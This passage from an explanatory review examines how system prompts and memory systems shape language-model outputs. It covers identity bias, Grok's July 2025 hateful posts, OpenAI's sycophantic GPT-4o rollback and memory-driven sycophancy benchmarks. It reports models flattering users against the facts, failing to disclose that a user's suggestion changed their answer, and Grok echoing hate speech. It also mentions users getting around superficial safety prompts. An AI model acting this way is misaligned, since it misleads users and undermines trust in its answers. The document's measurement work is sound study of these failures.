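Neumann and colleagues attribute the difference to position, but the wording changed too. The user's message contained only "I am" followed by the identity. The system prompt also contained an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", and this text replaced the usual statement that the model is a helpful assistant. The model may therefore have described centrists with hostility because it was following an instruction to take the user's side. Putting identical sentences in both places would isolate the effect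 of position.

The models also ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as patients waiting for an organ transplant. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. The two rankings differ in the order of one of the six pairs, B and C, so tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. In five of the six models, the rankings moved further from those given without any identity when the identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

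The user's identity should not affect which patient comes first, so a consistent effect would be a fault wherever the description of the user appears. But tau measures only how much a ranking changes, not whether any group of users gets worse decisions. Adding an irrelevant fact about the user, as a placebo, would show how much any added text reorders the cases. This control matters because descriptions of the user's habits and values, which named no group, changed the rankings even more than explicit identities did.

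### Testing without the product's prompt

A system prompt can also reduce a bias, in which case tests of the bare model give the wrong picture of the product. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The researchers swapped the two sides in half of the runs and calculated:

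Bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good cause's side − 0.5)

In the main test, which used no system prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 0.8, meaning that roughly 90% of its estimates fell on the side that helped the good cause. When Betley and colleagues added Anthropic's published prompt for its claude.ai chat service, the bias fell by more than half in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The main test therefore overstates this bias for people who use the chat service. A test with the chat prompt could understate it for a company that connects to the model directly and writes its own prompt.

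The most obvious instruction, "Don't give a biased answer", worked less well. Adding it to the question reduced the bias in Opus 4.6 but had little effect on Opus 4.7. None of the prompts consistently made the models' reasoning more transparent about the remaining bias.

It is unclear which part of the chat prompt made the difference. Another system prompt that emphasized honesty also had a large effect, and a single sentence saying that the question was part of an evaluation nearly eliminated the bias in Opus 4.7. Testing a neutral system prompt of the same length would show whether the content matters or whether any system prompt changes the model's behavior.

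### Whether internal change predicts behavior

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can also measure how much a system prompt changes them. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, gave 17 open models 100 general questions under 20 system prompts. They compared each layer's internal representations with and without the prompt, using a similarity score on which 1 means that the two have the same structure:

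Penetration = layers with a similarity below 0.95 ÷ all layers

The paper measured behavior by how little the wording of a model's answers overlapped from one system prompt to another. Models with higher penetration tended to give more varied answers, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Without the prompts that dictated a format, the correlation was 0.65. The p-value reported for the lower correlation, 0.032, fits a sample of about 11 models rather than 17, so that result may not cover all the models.

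Internal change therefore helps predict which models will vary their wording most, but not whether a prompt improves decisions, since a model can completely reword an answer and still reach the same conclusion.

Usama and Chang also compared types of prompt. In the 14 smaller models, persona prompts changed an average of 50.3% of layers, while safety prompts changed 7.3%, about the same as minimal prompts (4.9%). A prompt saying the model had no restrictions produced almost the same pattern as the safety prompts. Usama and Chang conclude that safety prompts act only superficially, and that this helps explain why users can get around them.

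The choice of questions weakens this conclusion. The 100 questions covered facts, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions, but no category consisted of harmful requests. A safety prompt or a prompt that lifts restrictions is unlikely to change how a model answers an ordinary question. Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment did include harmful requests, and its prompts changed how readily models refused.

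A better-supported result is that a simple classifier could identify the type of prompt from any layer with at least 85% accuracy, even from layers whose structure the prompt had barely changed. A model can therefore carry information about an instruction without changing much in response to it. Similarly, Liu and Liu's model could retrieve a risk disclosure that had no detectable effect on its recommendation.

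### Finding the lines behind Grok's offensive posts

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted offensive replies on the social network X, some with unprompted Nazi references. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced the behavior to a code update on the night of July 7. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the company said it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the responsible instructions.

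xAI identified three lines in Grok's instructions. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement above its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. On this account, Grok was obeying its instructions. A test of whether it matched the tone of a post would have given some of the offensive replies a high score.

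A line-by-line test is a counterfactual ablation in which each line is a context item. The following results are invented:

| Prompt | Offensive replies per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All three lines | 60 |
| Without the line about offending people | 10 |
| Without the line about tone | 10 |
| Without the line about being engaging | 60 |
| Without any of the three | 10 |

Here, the first two lines cause the problem only in combination, and the line about being engaging has no effect. In a long prompt, a developer would have to test lines in groups, as attribution methods do with passages.

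A large, repeatable drop shows that a line contributed to the behavior on the tested posts, with that model and the rest of that prompt. It doesn't show that the line is harmful elsewhere. An instruction to match a post's tone may be harmless in a thread about gardening, or in a model trained to be more resistant to hate speech. Deleting the line also removes only one contributing cause, so the same model could still produce offensive replies if given a different instruction or a user's request for them.

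The test takes many runs when failures are rare. If one reply in 1,000 is offensive, a developer needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A few hundred clean replies after a deletion are therefore weak evidence that the problem is gone. Models often name the wrong part of a prompt when asked which line was responsible, so asking them is not a reliable way to avoid these runs.

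The statement that Willison quotes includes no rates or number of runs, and leaves unclear whether xAI deleted the lines separately or together. It supports the claim that the three lines mattered as a group better than it supports any claim about a single line. Engadget reports that xAI also removed the outdated code behind the update, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. Because xAI made several changes at once, an end to the offensive replies would not by itself confirm the diagnosis.

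## Memory of past conversations and tasks

Models write most of the notes that an assistant keeps about its users and earlier tasks, whereas developers write system prompts. Suppose a user mentions in March that she has stopped eating meat. A language model extracts a short note from the conversation, such as "user is vegetarian", and the memory system stores it. When she asks for a recipe in June, the system searches its notes and inserts the closest matches into the model's context.

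Any of these steps can fail. Extraction can drop a detail, such as the fact that she was trying the diet for only a month. The system can delete the note to save space, or the search can miss it. The model can also fail to use the note, or apply it where it doesn't belong, such as in a recipe for someone else's party.

A recall score covers at most the steps that bring a saved note into the context. Many memory tests also check the final answer, but they mostly use questions that should be answerable from the note, such as what the user doesn't eat.

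### When recall predicts the answer

*What Should an Agent Remember?* (Huang, 2026) tested an agent that receives ten short facts in a row and can keep only five. The software then shows the model the three stored facts that best match a question about one of the ten. Recall is the share of questions for which the fact needed is among those three.

The agent's recall was 47.3%, and FLAN-T5-large, a small model, answered 36.3% of 300 questions correctly. When the fact reached the model, it answered correctly 73.2% of the time. In three other setups, including one that showed it all ten facts, this figure ranged from 70.7% to 74.7%. Accuracy was therefore almost proportional to recall:

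Accuracy = recall × accuracy when the fact arrives + lucky guesses

0.363 ≈ 0.473 × 0.732 + 0.017

The necessary fact was missing in 153 of the 191 wrong answers, so a developer would have been right to work on recall first. The agent had already deleted the missing facts, so a better search wouldn't have helped. When the agent kept only the latest five facts, recall was 100% if two or fewer facts had arrived after the necessary one, and 0% if six or more had.

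Huang also shows how a recall score can lead evaluators to credit the wrong step. An agent that kept everything and searched by relevance scored 68.7 points higher than one that kept and showed only recent facts. Better selection accounted for only 15.5 of those points, and access to facts the weaker agent had deleted accounted for the other 53.2.

Recall predicts accuracy so well here because the task is simple. The model answered no questions correctly without memory, each question needed one fact, and no stored fact supported a wrong answer. The nine irrelevant facts lowered accuracy by only one point.

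### Memories that should not decide the answer

Real memories also contain opinions, outdated preferences and mistakes. A user might mention being taught at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, and later ask whether it is. A model that says yes because of the stored remark is being sycophantic, which means agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions like this one, along with others where the model should use a memory. With Qwen3-8B and three memory systems (Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem), 61% to 62% of errors occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. For four older memory benchmarks, the share calculated from the paper's figures is only 8% to 22%. The main difference is that in the older tests the memory usually should decide the answer, so the main difficulty is finding it. Xiang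 and colleagues chose many of their questions to expose misuse, so their percentage doesn't estimate how often misuse happens in ordinary conversations.

Better recall can lower accuracy when the model should ignore a memory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% of factual questions correctly without memory, but 56.3% to 63.4% with each of seven memory systems. The model would probably have done better if the search had missed the user's remark.

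Other questions set verified evidence against a user's preference, such as a favorite laptop with worse specifications than a rival. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with Mem0:

| Retrieved | Share of cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 3.3% | 70.0% |
| Evidence and conflicting memory | 40.5% | 36.4% |
| Conflicting memory only | 51.5% | 6.5% |

The first two rows both have a perfect score for finding the evidence. The first row contains only about ten cases, but the same pattern appeared in a larger group of questions about changed preferences. Accuracy was 53.1% when Mem0 retrieved only the new preference and 26.4% when it retrieved the old one too. The two rows contain different questions, so some of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty. Deleting the conflicting memory and rerunning the same questions would measure its influence directly.

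A general instruction to use memory only when appropriate raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on conflicts by 31.6 points when the model had the full conversation, but lowered its accuracy by 13 to 21 points on questions where it should have used the memory. Some systems instead decide for each request whether to add a retrieved memory to the context. *Memadapter* (2026) gives MemGate as an example.

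### More notes, but few finished tasks

A memory can also be necessary without being sufficient. Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave three models 40 shopping tasks with six steps each, in which later choices could depend on earlier prices and preferences. At each step, the model saw the task background, the current question and up to three stored records, but not the earlier conversation. Each model attempted each task three times with each system:

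| Memory system | Records retrieved per run | Records marked as used | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 23.8% |
| Mem0 | 11.4 | 84% | 31.6% |
| Hindsight | 14.5 | 71% | 31.1% |
| Acontext | 14.7 | 15% | 26.1% |

Memory helped, but no system completed all six steps in more than 1.5% of runs. The benefit depended on the model. Mem0 raised the share of completed steps by 16.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but had no effect for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

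The comparison with no memory measures causal influence. The "marked as used" column doesn't, because the software counted a record as used if the model listed it or, when there was no list, mainly if its words overlapped with the answer. Acontext stores general descriptions of skills, which could shape an answer without sharing its words. Every Acontext store also started with two built-in descriptions, which inflated its retrieval count. The study shows that the number of records predicts performance poorly. It doesn't test recall, because nobody labeled which records each step needed.

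### Extraction that drops the correction

A developer can also give the model the whole earlier conversation instead of extracted notes. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Recalling Too Well*. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception and an assistant replies, then had a model answer a related multiple-choice question. Their sycophancy score, like the misleading rate in *RAG-Stress*, is the share of initially correct answers that switch to a particular wrong one, here the user's.

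These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| Context | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Full conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

The first row shows how often answers switched by chance. Memory had a much larger effect on the moral questions, perhaps partly because models treated the stored belief as a sign that the user wanted an answer based on their own values. Bensal and colleagues used a source that excluded controversial moral norms, so most people would reject the user's position.

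To find the cause, they swapped the content and the prompt that presents it. On the moral questions, sycophancy was:

| | Minimal prompt | Memory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted memories | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Replacing the conversation with extracted memories added 10 to 15 points, regardless of the prompt. Bensal and colleagues conclude that extraction is the main cause, because it often keeps the user's mistake and drops the assistant's correction. The memory prompt also added 4 to 9 points, so the way the software presents a memory matters.

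Results from changing the original conversation support their explanation. When the assistant challenged the mistake instead of supporting it, sycophancy fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, which stores some of what the assistant said. With Mem0, it barely changed (43.7% to 42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake.

Bensal and colleagues then replaced Mem0's notes with summaries that covered both speakers. Sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, while accuracy on a separate test of recall from long conversations rose only from 73.6% to 75.7%. The recall test alone would have shown almost no difference between the two systems. The summary system has no way to reconcile new information with old, so it may work less well as conversations accumulate.

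Memory can correct a model as well as mislead it. When the user's stored belief was right, Mem0 led models to correct their answers to 87% of the moral questions they had first got wrong. Removing the memory system would also remove this benefit.

Extraction can't explain all memory-related sycophancy. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, giving DeepSeek-V4-Flash the full conversation lowered its accuracy on factual questions by 12.7 points, about as much as the memory systems did. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that sycophancy failures rose even when all the memories were true, from 19.3% of cases without memory to roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with it. Users may not notice this influence, since models often don't disclose that a user's suggestion changed their answer.

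### OpenAI's rollback of a ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including changes to user feedback, memory and how recent the data was. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem.

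The tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because of the users' positive response.

Testing each change separately can't detect a problem that arises only when the changes are combined, and in this case no release test measured the behavior that went wrong. The evidence that memory contributed is much weaker. OpenAI writes that memory can worsen sycophancy "in some cases", but that it has no evidence of a broad increase, and it puts more emphasis on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its account doesn't include results for the update with only the memory change removed, which would have shown how much memory contributed.

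### Lessons from chance outcomes

Agents also store lessons from their own work. A lesson can be based on a true event and still mislead, because a good decision sometimes fails by chance. If a tool has succeeded in 255 of 300 runs, one more failure lowers its success rate only from 85.0% to 84.7%, which is no reason to switch to a much less reliable tool.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether agents switch tools anyway. In each of 256 invented tasks, an agent chose between two tools, one with a recorded success rate of 80% to 93% and the other with a rate of 50% to 70%. A model first read an account of one previous run and wrote a lesson from it. A new session of the same model then saw the full record, the previous result and one note, and chose a tool. Nakayashiki fixed and published the analysis plan before collecting data from 11 models.

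These are the rates at which models chose the worse tool after a run with the better one:

| Note in memory | Previous run failed | Previous run succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson from the failure | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Lesson from a success | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Irrelevant note | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The irrelevant note is a placebo edit. It shows that neither a reported failure nor the presence of a note was enough to change the choice. The lesson had almost no effect when the previous run had succeeded, so the harm came from combining the lesson with the reported failure. The experiment can't show whether the lesson's advice mattered or whether mentioning the failure twice was enough. The note always reached the model, so a recall score would be perfect in every cell of the table.

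Models varied widely around this average. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading the lesson from a failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Not all the switches were clear mistakes, since a recent failure can mean that a tool is currently broken. The lesson's effect was 18.1 points when the record left this possibility open and 4.2 points when it included a statement that failures were independent.

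Two changes to the instructions for writing the lesson reduced the harm. Asking the writer to judge the decision only by what the agent knew at the time lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, and allowing the writer to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither change helped every model. Lucky successes with the worse tool had almost no effect on later choices, possibly because the record still clearly favored the better tool.

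### Hiring and advice

Generalizing from a few outcomes does more harm when the outcomes concern people. Tech Brew describes a hiring simulation in which newer models, relying on only a few past results, sorted ethnic groups into different types of job more than older models did. Better memory could worsen this, though that remains a prediction.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, tested memory directly. They simulated 100 exchanges in which a user asked ordinary questions, some of them wrapped in a biased story, such as one blaming a setback on a group's supposed traits. At intervals, the models scored people from 0 to 100 on matters such as salary, creditworthiness and cultural fit. The people's descriptions were identical except for their group. The measure of bias is the spread of the group averages:

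Spread = √(average over groups of (group average − overall average)²)

If three groups average 60, 55 and 50, the spread is 4.1. When 30% of the questions contained a biased story, the spread for DeepSeek-V3.1 grew over 80 exchanges by 5.65 points with the memory system Mem0 and by 1.72 with Letta, another memory system. For Claude Haiku 3, it grew by 0.72 with Mem0 and 0.23 with Letta. The increase therefore depended on both the memory system and the model.

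Stories about one kind of group also affected decisions about others. Bias increased in 70% of these cross-category comparisons, compared with about 50% expected from random changes. These figures compare later decisions with those at the start, so some of the change could come from the added text, whatever its content. Ma and colleagues also simulated histories without biased stories, which would be a better baseline.

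DeepSeek-V3.1's increase with Mem0 fell from 5.65 to 2.55 points when a second instance of the model flagged biased memories. The increase was 6.25 points when the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B did the flagging, so the benefit depended on which model did the flagging. A filter for offensive phrases might not help, because a memory can bias an agent's actions without containing an explicit stereotype, as *Memories That Discriminate*, a study of hiring agents, points out.

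Memories can bias answers even when the question isn't about the user. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave models standard tests of emotional understanding, which describe other people in hypothetical situations. Models scored better when the stored profile described a privileged user than a disadvantaged one. The profile was irrelevant to the correct answer, so any consistent influence was a fault, even if the system recalled the profile accurately.

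### Shuffling the records

Comparing a system with and without memory shows whether memory helps, but not whether the content of the memories is responsible. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, separated the two in a test with simulated robots. A robot first sees which drawer holds an object. After several unrelated episodes, it faces closed drawers and has to choose one of two. In a control condition, Luo and colleagues shuffled the stored records, so that the robot still had a memory but the records no longer matched the right facts:

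| Memory | Correct drawer chosen | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 100.0% | 74.3% |
| None | 53.0% | 39.1% |
| Shuffled | 51.5% | 38.6% |

Shuffled records were no better than none, so the benefit came from having the right facts, not just a memory. Scoring the choice separately also shows that the remaining failures with full memory came from the robot's movements. Because a fixed matching rule made the choices, the design is more widely useful than the perfect score, which doesn't show how well a language model would use such records.

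A more specific test swaps in a different record, which either preserves the relevant fact or changes it:

Effect of the fact = outcomes changed by a different fact − outcomes changed by the same fact

With the drawer records, a different fact changed all 401 choices and the same fact changed none. For robots that stored memories as learned numbers and had to remember a color, records with a different fact changed 14.2% of outcomes and records with the same fact changed 13.1%. The smallest possible change to the stored numbers changed 11.9%, although the procedure for inserting it may have contributed. Exact copies changed none. These robots were sensitive to changes in memory but showed little sign of using the remembered color. Their success rate was close to chance, so they may have made little use of memory.

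As with answers lost after retrieval, most of these changes did not show up in the average. In the three-color version, different facts changed 16% of outcomes, but the success rate fell by only 3.6 points.

A developer could run the same test on an assistant that remembers its users. The developer would compare the assistant's answers to each question when it has the user's own notes, another user's notes, reworded notes, and notes with one relevant fact changed. If rewording changes the answers as often as changing the fact does, the notes influence the assistant, but there is no evidence that it uses their content.
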